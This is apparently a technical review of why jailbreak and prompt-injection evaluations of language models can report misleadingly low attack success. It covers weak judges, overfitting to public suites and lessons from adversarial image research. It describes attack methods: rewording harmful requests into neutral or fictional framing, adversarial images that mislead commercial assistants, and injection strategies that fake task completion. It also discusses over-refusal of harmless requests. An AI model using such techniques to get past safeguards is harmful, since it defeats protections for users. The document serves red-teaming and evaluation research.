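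With correct scoring, those 39 cases would have looked like successful defenses. But the benchmark reported high attack success for some models because it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, even if the agent used it for the user's task. For example, an agent that queried a database because the user asked it to could count as hijacked. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded runs by what the agent did with each tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. With both errors fixed, Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from the reported 62.8% to zero.

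This zero is more informative than one from attacks that never reached the model, since the model opened the material containing the injection in 41 of 43 cases. But the attacks were static, and Shaw doesn't conclude that the model is safe. Shaw's replacement software won't start if an injection has no valid location, if the user's task wouldn't lead the agent to read it, or if the attacker's goal can't be achieved in that environment. Testers can also run the suite on an undefended system first. If that also scores zero, they should suspect the attacks or the software before crediting any defense.

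### Judges that miss successful attacks

Even if an attack arrives and works, it counts only if the judge notices. A judge's *recall* $r$ is the share of real successes that it marks as successes. If the true ASR is $p$, each attempt has a probability $pr$ of producing a recorded success. Assuming the judge raises no false alarms and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ attempts is

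$$(1-pr)^n.$$

Suppose the true ASR is 2% and the tester makes 200 attempts. With a perfect judge, the chance of recording zero successes is $0.98^{200}$, or about 1.8%. If the judge misses 30% of successes, the chance rises to $0.986^{200}$, or about 6%. The rule-of-three upper bound also rises, from $3/n$ to roughly $3/(nr)$, where $n$ is the number of attempts and $r$ is the fraction of successes the judge catches.

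To find out how high recall is in practice, Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. One was HarmBench's own classifier. The others were small general-purpose chat models with a short instruction to grade the response. Applying their recall to the example gives very different results:

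| Judge | Recall | Chance of a zero if true ASR is 2% | 95% upper bound after a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 50% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 79% | 25% |

A tester using the weakest judge would probably see a score of zero even though about four of the 200 attacks had worked. Larger models may judge much more accurately, and Gao didn't tune the grading instructions. In *ATTCK-R* (2026), the best of three candidate judges, GPT-OSS-20B, missed about 15% of violations in a sample of 300 conversations.

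Tone can also mislead a judge. When Gao added one sentence of refusal before a harmful response and changed nothing else, the three chat models reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts, while the HarmBench classifier reversed 0.4%. A defense that taught a model to apologize before complying could therefore lower the model's measured ASR without preventing any harm.

Some responses never get a verdict, for instance because a provider's filter cut them off halfway. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that most testing software silently counts these as failed attacks. The paper argues that they are more likely than other responses to come from working attacks, because a working attack is what triggers the filter. If 40% of the real successes never reach a judge with 70% recall, its effective recall is 42%, and the chance of a zero in the example rises from 6% to about 18%. Whether an interrupted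 answer is a success depends on how much the attacker received, so testers should report such cases separately.

### Why the usual check on judges doesn't help

Much of the research on judges concerns false alarms, which make attacks look more successful than they are. In *JailMeter* (2026), one judge caught 98.63% of the real successes, but only 29.09% of the responses it flagged were successes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six judging methods on the same 400 labeled responses. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. The two best methods broke the decision into smaller questions instead of asking for one overall verdict.

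Scoring errors can produce a false zero only when the scorer misses successful attacks. False alarms, where the scorer counts a failed attack as a success, can distort the starting attack success rate (ASR) of an undefended system, but they can't produce a zero. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) proposes a judging method that accepts more missed successes to avoid false alarms. That tradeoff is reasonable for checking a claim that an attack works 95% of the time, but wrong for checking a claim that it never works.

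The standard way to check an automated judge is to have people review only the responses it flagged as harmful, which can't reveal successful attacks it missed. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 flagged responses and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. On a balanced sample from this set, four other judges were not much better than chance. The researchers didn't label unflagged responses because almost all of them would have been real refusals. This saves a lot of work, but when a suite scores zero, there are no flagged responses to review.

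Reading a random sample of the unflagged responses isn't very effective either. In the example with 30% missed successes, only about 0.6% of responses are successes that the judge missed, so someone who read 100 would have less than a 50% chance of finding one. It's more efficient to collect successful attacks on an undefended system, confirm them by hand, and see how many the judge catches. This works only if the defended system's harmful responses look like the undefended system's, and Gao's test with the added refusal shows that they may not.

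### Errors elsewhere in the evaluation

Small technical choices can weaken an attack without anyone noticing. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B with several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as how the software formatted the conversation and how much it compressed the model. Without a system prompt, the rate was 47%.

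In another test, mishandling an invisible whitespace character reduced GCG's success by 28%. Such a mistake causes no error message and only makes the model look more robust. Success rates also varied with the judge, differing by up to 25% for some attacks when HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT, another popular judge, scored more than five million responses.

None of these differences would reduce a success rate of 80% to zero on its own. But if an attack succeeds only 2% or 3% of the time, a weaker implementation and a judge with poor recall could together bring the measured rate to zero. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting results from more than one judge and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense.

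### Why attack success must be read with utility

A system that refuses every request scores zero against every possible attack, so distinguishing it from a robust system requires measuring utility rather than using better attacks.

When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added an off-the-shelf injection detector to GPT-4o on τ-bench, the attack success rate fell to zero, as it did with their output filter. But with the detector, the agent completed only 6.90% of its tasks, compared with more than half without a defense.

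Utility under attack matters separately from the hijacking rate, because an attacker may be satisfied with stopping the agent from working. With the same detector on AgentDojo, attacks hijacked the agent in only 7.95% of cases but roughly halved the share of tasks it completed, from 41.49% without an attack to 21.14% with one.

Once defenses reach zero ASR, utility may be the only score that separates them. On AgentDojo, using both filters gives the same ASR as the output filter alone but about 16 points less utility, so a developer might drop the input filter. But AgentDojo can't show whether the input filter would limit the damage from an injection that gets past the output filter, because none of its attacks do.

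For chatbots, the equivalent problem is *over-refusal*, or refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to stab a balloon. Beyer and colleagues found that many papers on defenses report only general tests of ability, which contain few such requests. A model could therefore refuse every question that mentions a knife without lowering its score.

Models that can't do the task also appear secure. In Shaw's tests, a small coding model failed to produce a valid tool call on any of ten simple tasks, so no injection could have made it misuse a tool. Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable. Chance also affects utility scores. One defense in the same study raised the share of legitimate tasks that failed from 7.7% to 11.5% without stopping any more attacks, but that is a difference of only two tasks out of 52.

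## How did the same problem appear in image classification?

Researchers working on image classifiers had the same problem several years earlier. Between 2017 and 2020, three papers retested 32 published defenses with stronger attacks than the original tests had used, and broke or weakened 30 of them.

An *adversarial image* is a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier label it incorrectly. The symbol $\varepsilon$ is the limit on how much each pixel may change, usually 8 brightness levels out of 255 for color photographs. Many of the tests below use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories such as trucks and airplanes. Researchers usually report *robust accuracy*, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, so high robust accuracy means a low attack success rate (ASR).

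### One-step and repeated attacks

Developers train a classifier by reducing its *loss* $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct label. An attacker can use the same calculation in reverse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel of the image $x$, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel in the harmful direction by the full amount allowed:

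$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

This works well only if the slope at the original image continues all the way to the limit. The repeated attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recalculates the gradient after each one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left[x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\right].$$

Here $\Pi$ is the projection, which brings any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit.

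Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained the same large network in three ways and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Training images | No attack | One-step attack | Repeated attack, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Altered by the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by the repeated attack | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

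The network trained on one-step attacks misclassified every image altered by the repeated attack, which had the same limit on pixel changes. The network did better on images altered by the one-step attack than on ordinary ones, so a developer who tested it with only that attack would think the problem was solved.

### How training can defeat only the weak attack

Suppose a classifier misclassifies an image when a certain pixel is 4 levels brighter, but not when it is 8 levels brighter. The one-step attack tests only 8 and misses the error. A repeated attack that moves 2 levels at a time reaches 4 and finds it.

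Now suppose the developer trains the network on one-step attacks. For each training image, the software calculates the attack, moves every pixel by exactly 8 levels, and adjusts the network to give the altered image its correct label. Training never includes a change of 4 levels, so the network can learn to classify images correctly after a change of 8 levels but still misclassify them after a change of 4. Training also changes the gradient, so the attack may start producing changes that don't cause errors.

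Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called this failure *catastrophic overfitting* in *Fast is better than free*. Their network trained on one-step attacks had 85.18% accuracy on ordinary images and 0.00% under a strong repeated attack. When they started each training attack from a random point within the limit, so that pixels moved by varying amounts, robust accuracy rose to 44.01%. Doubling the step size pushed the changes back out to the limit, and robust accuracy fell to zero again. One-step training can therefore work, but only if its attacks vary enough.

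The failure can be sudden. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes an experiment in which accuracy against the one-step attack jumped around the thirteenth pass through the training data, just as accuracy against the repeated attack collapsed. A developer who watched only the one-step score would have thought the model was improving.

A network trained on a one-step attack can also learn to identify the correct label from the attack's changes to the image, because the attack calculates those changes from the label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) called this *label leaking*. One network in the paper was 76.6% accurate on ordinary images but 86% to 89% accurate on images altered by the attack it had trained on.

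### Gradient masking

A defense can also stop gradient-based attacks by making the gradient useless, even though the adversarial images still exist. This is *gradient masking*. It can happen by accident, as in an example from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A classifier gives each possible label $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If $y$ is the correct label, the gradient of the usual loss is

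$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i.$$

Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change which label scores highest, so the classifier makes the same decisions. But it pushes $p_y$ so close to 1, and the other probabilities so close to 0, that the computer rounds the whole gradient to zero. The repeated attack then has no direction to follow and fails. Croce and Hein found a published model whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel. When they divided its scores by a constant, the same attack worked much better.

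*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists signs that a defense is masking gradients. These include a one-step attack beating one that takes many steps, and an attacker who can't see inside the model doing better than one who can. Another sign is an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on pixel changes. Such an attack should always succeed because it could replace the whole picture, so its failure must have a cause other than robustness.

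### Three rounds of broken defenses

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting adversarial images. One retrained the classifier with an extra category for attacked images. On handwritten digits, it detected 98.5% of attacks by someone who didn't know about the defense. The same attack algorithm succeeded every time when Carlini and Wagner ran it directly on the defended classifier, while changing the image only about 10% more.

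Another detector depended on a quirk of the digit collection. The border pixels of genuine images were almost always black, while existing attacks left faint marks there. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged, and the detector didn't work at all on color photographs.

The strongest of the ten detectors randomly switched off parts of the network and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They found that their loss was hard to optimize, replaced it, and then succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have greatly overestimated the detector. They still considered it the only one "not completely broken", because attacks on color photographs needed about five times as much change, though people still couldn't see it.

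Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from a defense's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially. One of the six randomly resized each image and added a border before classifying it. Its developers had tested it with attacks that used a small, fixed set of random patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over many random choices, so that the altered image would fool the classifier regardless of the resizing and border, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

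Another of the seven defenses replaced each pixel's brightness with a string of ones and zeros, which disrupted the gradient. In its published results, robust accuracy was 80% against an attacker with full access to the model but 67% on images built on a different model. This was a warning sign, because full access should make an attack stronger. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

By 2020, nearly all new defense papers included adaptive attacks, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still got past all thirteen defenses they chose, most of which had already been tested with such attacks. One defense kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, which made the loss jump erratically after tiny changes to the image. Tramèr and colleagues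 smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and robust accuracy fell from the reported 50.0% to 0.16%. The defense included training on adversarial images, which can achieve higher robust accuracy on its own.

The original researchers had often taken an attack that broke an earlier defense and called it adaptive without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses with existing techniques, but no single attack would have worked on all of them.

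### Stronger training and standard tests

The most durable response was to put the strong attack inside the training process. Mądry and colleagues looked for network settings $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The repeated attack approximates the inner maximum, and training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the images it finds. Each attack targets the current network, so a change that defeats earlier attack images doesn't help if new ones are easy to find. Athalye and colleagues couldn't disprove the claims for this method, and measured 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.5% for ordinary training. More than half of the images were still vulnerable, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by about eight percentage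 points.

Researchers also needed a test that didn't depend on how hard developers tried to break their own defenses. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of the repeated attack that set their step sizes automatically and use different losses. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models.

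RobustBench, a public ranking, had applied this test to more than 120 defenses by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). It lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate of its robust accuracy, so it can include results from stronger attacks.

AutoAttack is harder to overfit than a stored suite because it searches for new adversarial images for each model. But its search methods are fixed, and a defense can still interfere with them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that researchers developed existing attacks against existing defenses, so those attacks may work badly on a new one. Withstanding them is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Croce and Hein likewise describe AutoAttack as a minimum test.

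Later results support this. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) introduced a program that assembles an attack for each defense from reusable parts, such as losses and ways around masked gradients. On 10 of 24 defenses, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial images than AutoAttack. The program automates part of the work of designing adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues had argued couldn't be automated, but it still depends on parts that people took from earlier attacks.

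### Where image robustness stands now

The problem remains largely unsolved, even for changes too small to see. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues ran the ordinary repeated attack on publicly available image models and sent the altered pictures to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make six systems misidentify people or accept forbidden images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. They also altered a photograph of a watch to make a shopping assistant recommend that watch. Safety training doesn't help here because the assistant gives an honest answer based on a misread image.

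Some defenses come with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label. Cullen, Montague and colleagues note in *Position* (2025) that such a proof doesn't show that the label is correct.

### What does not transfer to language models

Even this limited progress depended on conditions that don't hold for language models. Image researchers agreed on a limit to how much an attack could change an image. Carlini and colleagues admit that real attackers needn't respect this limit, but it makes defenses comparable, and a model that fails within it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Text has no equivalent limit, because a long role-play can leave a harmful request intact, while changing one word can turn it into a different request. Without a limit, researchers also disagree about what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example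 of asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has supplied, which succeeds but reveals no meaningful weakness.

Success is also harder to define for jailbreaks than for image attacks. An image attack works if the classifier gives the wrong label, which a program can check. Whether an answer is harmful depends on the context and on how much it would help someone do harm. If a language model judges the answers and a defense uses the same model as a filter, the defense will block everything the judge would mark as harmful and get a perfect score, even if the model misses some dangerous answers. Some researchers think jailbreaks may still be the simpler problem in principle, because a language model only has to avoid certain behavior, while an image classifier has to find the right label for every picture.

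Automatic search works less well on text than on images, and this is the biggest difference for testing. The gradient gives a useful direction for changing pixels because they can change by tiny amounts, but words can't. The goal is also less exact. GCG looks for inputs that make the model begin its reply by agreeing, but such a reply isn't always harmful. In 2025, Rando and colleagues judged that people were still better than programs at finding the worst inputs for language models. If AutoAttack fails against an image classifier, that is some evidence that the classifier is robust within the size limit. A failed automatic search against a language model is much weaker evidence, because a person might still find an attack that works.

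## Why do mitigations overfit to known attacks?

Defenses for language models can overfit to known attacks, much as image classifiers trained on one-step attacks did. This can happen because developers train on the same attacks they test with, because the defense learns to react to an attack's wording instead of its intent, or because developers try many versions and keep the one with the best score. A model might also recognize a well-known attack as a test, although there is much less evidence for this.

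### Training on the probes or close copies

Public suites such as AdvBench and HarmBench are on the internet, where developers collect training data. A developer may deliberately train a filter on them because they are convenient examples of harmful requests, or may collect them by accident along with other web pages. Yu and colleagues warn that models may already have seen test items that were supposed to be held out. This is called *contamination*, and it means a good score may show only that the model memorized the answers.

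Removing exact copies from the training data isn't enough, because many probes are nearly identical. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared the 520 instructions in its copy of AdvBench using a model that scores how similar two texts are. At a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the instructions had a near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems. If a developer randomly splits AdvBench into training and test halves, many test items will therefore have a close copy in the training half.

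One way to look for contamination is to compare performance on public and newly written prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. The best filter on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of them correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

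Part of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless conversations, which most filters correctly allow, while only 10 of the new prompts are harmless. A filter that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young also reports each filter's accuracy on harmless prompts, which makes it possible to estimate how many of the harmful ones it caught:

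| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Qwen3Guard-8B still falls by about 60 points. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's drop of 26 points almost disappears, because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets.

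Even Qwen3Guard-8B's drop doesn't prove that it had memorized the public prompts. The new prompts differ in style, placing requests in business or research settings, and Young acknowledges that they may be biased toward styles expected to succeed. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get access to the vendor database, a request that a filter might reasonably allow. Young concludes that the results can't prove contamination.

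In a more extreme case, *GuardNet* (2026) reports that ProtectAI's detector had a perfect F1 score on a test set that overlapped with public data, and a score of zero on 200 prompts it hadn't seen. The paper calls this evidence of memorization, but the detector probably scored zero because it was designed to find prompt injections, and the harmful prompts among the 200 were plain harmful requests. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that ProtectAI's detector also caught none of the harmful requests in a much larger collection.

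### Learning which collection a prompt came from

A defense can overfit even if no test item appears in its training data, because items from the same source share features. Fomin studied this with small classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activity as it reads them. The training data consisted of 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Some datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier could therefore do well by learning that text formatted like an Enron email is harmless, without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier that Fomin trained to identify each prompt's source dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

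The usual test holds back some prompts from each dataset, so the classifier has trained on others from the same source. Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on the missing one. The score, area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that the classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, the AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on Fomin's, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to about 9%. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

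The loss varied widely between datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. When Fomin left out HarmBench, the classifier caught 42.8% of its requests.

Fomin then looked for the features responsible for the gap. Of the 50 most influential features in one Llama classifier, 14 lost at least half their weight when a particular dataset was left out of training. But removing all 14 hardly changed the AUC, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard techniques for making classifiers less dependent on their data sources also failed to close the gap. One reason may be that the signals that identify a dataset overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing the dataset signals also damages the attack signals.

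### What happens when the alarming words are gone?

Golchin and Wetter studied a different surface cue, the wording of the requests. They counted the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found many that openly express bad intentions, such as "steal" and "without getting caught". Others, such as a request for step-by-step instructions, are innocent on their own but become warning signs in a dangerous context. Golchin and Wetter call both kinds *triggering cues* and argue that real attackers rarely describe their plans so openly. If models refuse mainly because of these cues, a low attack success rate (ASR) on these suites is little evidence of how the models handle requests without them.

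To find out, they removed the cues and sent the requests again. They first kept one item from each group of near-duplicates, which left 207 instructions from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. Then, in each request, they replaced alarming words with neutral or descriptive ones and moved real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game world. They wrote a few of these versions by hand as examples for GPT-5.1, which rewrote the rest.

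A rewrite might lose the harmful goal, in which case a helpful answer would be harmless. To guard against this, GPT-4o described the harmful goal of each original request, and GPT-5.1 judged every response against that description. It rated how harmful the response was and how well its details would work in the real world with reasonable adjustments. An attack succeeded only if both ratings were in the top three of five levels. For responses to the original requests, only the harmfulness rating had to be that high, so the standard was stricter for the rewrites.

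The ASR rose sharply for all ten models. These are the results for six of them, with the average for all ten:

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 81.18% | 0.50% | 89.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00% | 95.65% | 0.50% | 83.00% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.48% | 86.96% | 4.00% | 70.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93% | 82.61% | 11.00% | 78.50% |
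| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42% | 79.71% | 8.50% | 70.50% |
| Grok 4 | 17.87% | 90.82% | 36.00% | 80.00% |
| Average of ten models | 3.86% | 87.54% | 10.55% | 79.10% |

The method also worked on StrongREJECT, a suite that Golchin and Wetter hadn't used to design it. The average ASR there rose from 3.54% to 88.06% with Claude Sonnet 4 in place of Sonnet 3.7. When GPT-5.1 revised the rewrites that had failed, the ASR reached at least 90% for every model within a few rounds.

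The rewrites also added fiction, a well-known jailbreak technique, so these results don't show that the alarming words alone were responsible. Golchin and Wetter compared the original requests only with versions that had both changes, so the fictional settings may account for much of the increase. Galisai and colleagues' experiments with literary rewrites also suggest that style can have a large effect.

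The evidence that the rewrites kept their harmful goals is also indirect. GPT-5.1 wrote the rewrites and also judged the responses. Three human experts checked 100 responses, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5.1's 90% of the time for harm and 94% for practical use, which is higher than the experts' agreement with one another. But the experts rated the responses and didn't compare the rewritten requests with the originals. If GPT-5.1 overestimated how well advice from a game world would work in reality, the true attack success rate is lower.

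Still, an increase from 4% to 88% is too large for moderate judging errors to explain. A model that scores zero on AdvBench may well answer the same request when it is phrased in neutral words or presented as fiction.

Golchin and Wetter also think developers' internal tests and safety training probably depend on similar cues, since models that pass the internal tests fail on the rewrites. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' behavior and didn't examine the internal tests.

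### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also overfit to a suite without training on anything. Suppose a developer writes 50 variants of a filter's instructions. Each variant has a true ASR of 5%, and the developer tests each on 100 probes. One variant has only a 0.6% chance of blocking every probe, but if the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 26%:

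$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.0059, \qquad 1-(1-0.0059)^{50} \approx 0.26.$$

The best variant has about an 85% chance of letting through at most one probe. A developer who publishes only the best result will therefore usually report an ASR of 0% or 1% for a defense whose true ASR is 5%. If the reported ASR is 0%, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3%, which is below the true rate. The rule is valid only if the developer chose the defense before seeing the scores.

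If the developer listed the variants in advance, a simple correction is to divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among all 50, which leaves 0.1% for each. Solving $(1-p)^{100} = 0.001$ then gives an upper bound of 6.7%. To bring the bound back to about 3%, the tester would need roughly 230 probes instead of 100.

The 26% figure is too high if the variants have similar weaknesses. If all 50 failed on exactly the same probes, the chance that any scored zero would be only 0.6%. But developers usually work on one variant at a time. They test it, look at the attacks that got through, change the defense and test again. In this example, about five of the 100 probes would get past the first variant. The developer could add a rule against each of the five and score zero on the second attempt, even if the ASR on new attacks had hardly changed.

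*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman et al., 2015) explains why overfitting to a reused test set is hard to correct. Statistical guarantees for a test set assume that the variant being tested doesn't depend on the test data. This stops being true once a developer uses one score to choose the next variant, and there is then no fixed list of variants to correct for. The paper's solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the developer and the test set. If a variant does about equally well on the training and test sets, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns a deliberately imprecise test score. The developer learns so little about the test items that the same set can stay valid for a very large number of checks. But the proof assumes that test items are drawn independently from one distribution, which is rarely true of attack suites.

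Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how misleading a reused test set can become. In many machine-learning competitions, contestants submit predicted labels for test items and see their score on a public leaderboard. Suppose each label is either 0 or 1. A contestant who knows nothing about the problem can submit many sets of random guesses, keep those that score better than half, and combine them by majority vote. Each of these sets matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. After $k$ submissions on $n$ items, the false improvement is on the order of

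$$\sqrt{k/n}.$$

In a simulation with 12,000 labels, the leaderboard used 4,000 of them. The combined guesses appeared to do much better than chance on those 4,000, but were right only about half the time on the other 8,000.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of $k$ instead of its square root. In a real contest on predicting photo quality, however, they found little overfitting after 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. They suggest that a test set stays useful when contestants only check whether each new version is clearly better than the last, because this is close to what their remedy enforces.

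That explanation is less reassuring for attack suites because a developer with a public suite can read every probe that succeeded and write a rule against it, whereas contestants saw only a score.

Companies choose among many variants when a ranking matters to them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 variants there, and the site didn't require companies to publish every score. The paper also found that training a model on data from the site raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so these results don't show how often developers of security defenses choose among variants.

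### Recognizing a test

A model that has seen AdvBench in its training data might also recognize the requests as a test and be more careful than it would be with a real user. Golchin and Wetter's results can't confirm this, because a model that recognized the test and a model that reacted to alarming words would both refuse the original request and answer the rewritten one. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence that the model had identified the request as a test, for example in its written reasoning, or a comparison with new requests that are as blunt as AdvBench's.

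### How to detect overfitting

Rewriting the probes is the easiest check because it needs no new training. To find out which change matters, a tester could write four versions of each probe, combining alarming or neutral wording with a real or fictional setting. If neutral wording alone raises the ASR, the defense depends on alarming wording. Someone also needs to check that each rewrite keeps the original's harmful goal, because a good defense would look bad if answers to harmless requests counted as successful attacks.

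The reverse check uses harmless requests that sound alarming. The *XSTest* suite pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of the safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%, and concludes that wording can trigger refusals even when a request is clearly harmless. But rates this low also show that these models rarely refuse because of wording alone.

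A stronger check is to leave a whole family of attacks out of training and tuning. Fomin's results show why holding back random items isn't enough, since the classifiers scored 0.997 on new items from familiar datasets. Leaving out one dataset at a time requires retraining the defense each time, which takes minutes for a small classifier but may be too expensive for a large model. If two datasets came from the same method, leaving out only one will make the defense look better than it is. If the developer uses the results to choose between defenses, the held-out family gradually becomes part of the tuning data, for the reasons Dwork and colleagues describe.

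Testers can also compare public items with private ones. The two sets need the same proportion of harmless prompts, as Young's figures show, and should be similar in style and difficulty. Ideally, the same people would write both sets in the same way and publish only one. With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so a small gap between the sets could be due to chance.

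None of these checks can show that a defense is good. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both of Young's sets, but only about a fifth in each.

### Does training on varied attacks generalize?

Training on known attacks often helps against unfamiliar ones. Fomin's classifiers had an AUC of 0.912 on datasets not used in training, which is worse than 0.996 but far better than the 0.5 of random guessing. The Llama classifier still caught 90.8% of AdvBench's requests when AdvBench was left out of training.

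In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefits and the limits of this kind of training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on fixed attack templates and on injections written by RL-Hammer, a language model used as an attacker. RL-Hammer writes several injections at a time, earns a reward for each one that gets the agent to do the attacker's task as well as the user's, and learns to write more like the successful ones.

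On AgentDojo, this training lowered the average ASR of unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, but the ASR of one unseen family, InjecAgent-style injections, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. He and colleagues trace this to a lack of variety in RL-Hammer's injections. Once RL-Hammer found a formulation that worked, its reward favored small variations on it. Most of its injections ended up following two templates, so a defense trained on ten thousand of them learns little more than how to resist those two.

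The training attacks lack what He and colleagues call *strategy coverage*, which means using many different ways to get the agent to act on the attacker's request. One strategy is to pretend that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun. Another is to disguise the attacker's task as an item on the agent's own to-do list. Rewording either attack adds a training example but not a new strategy.

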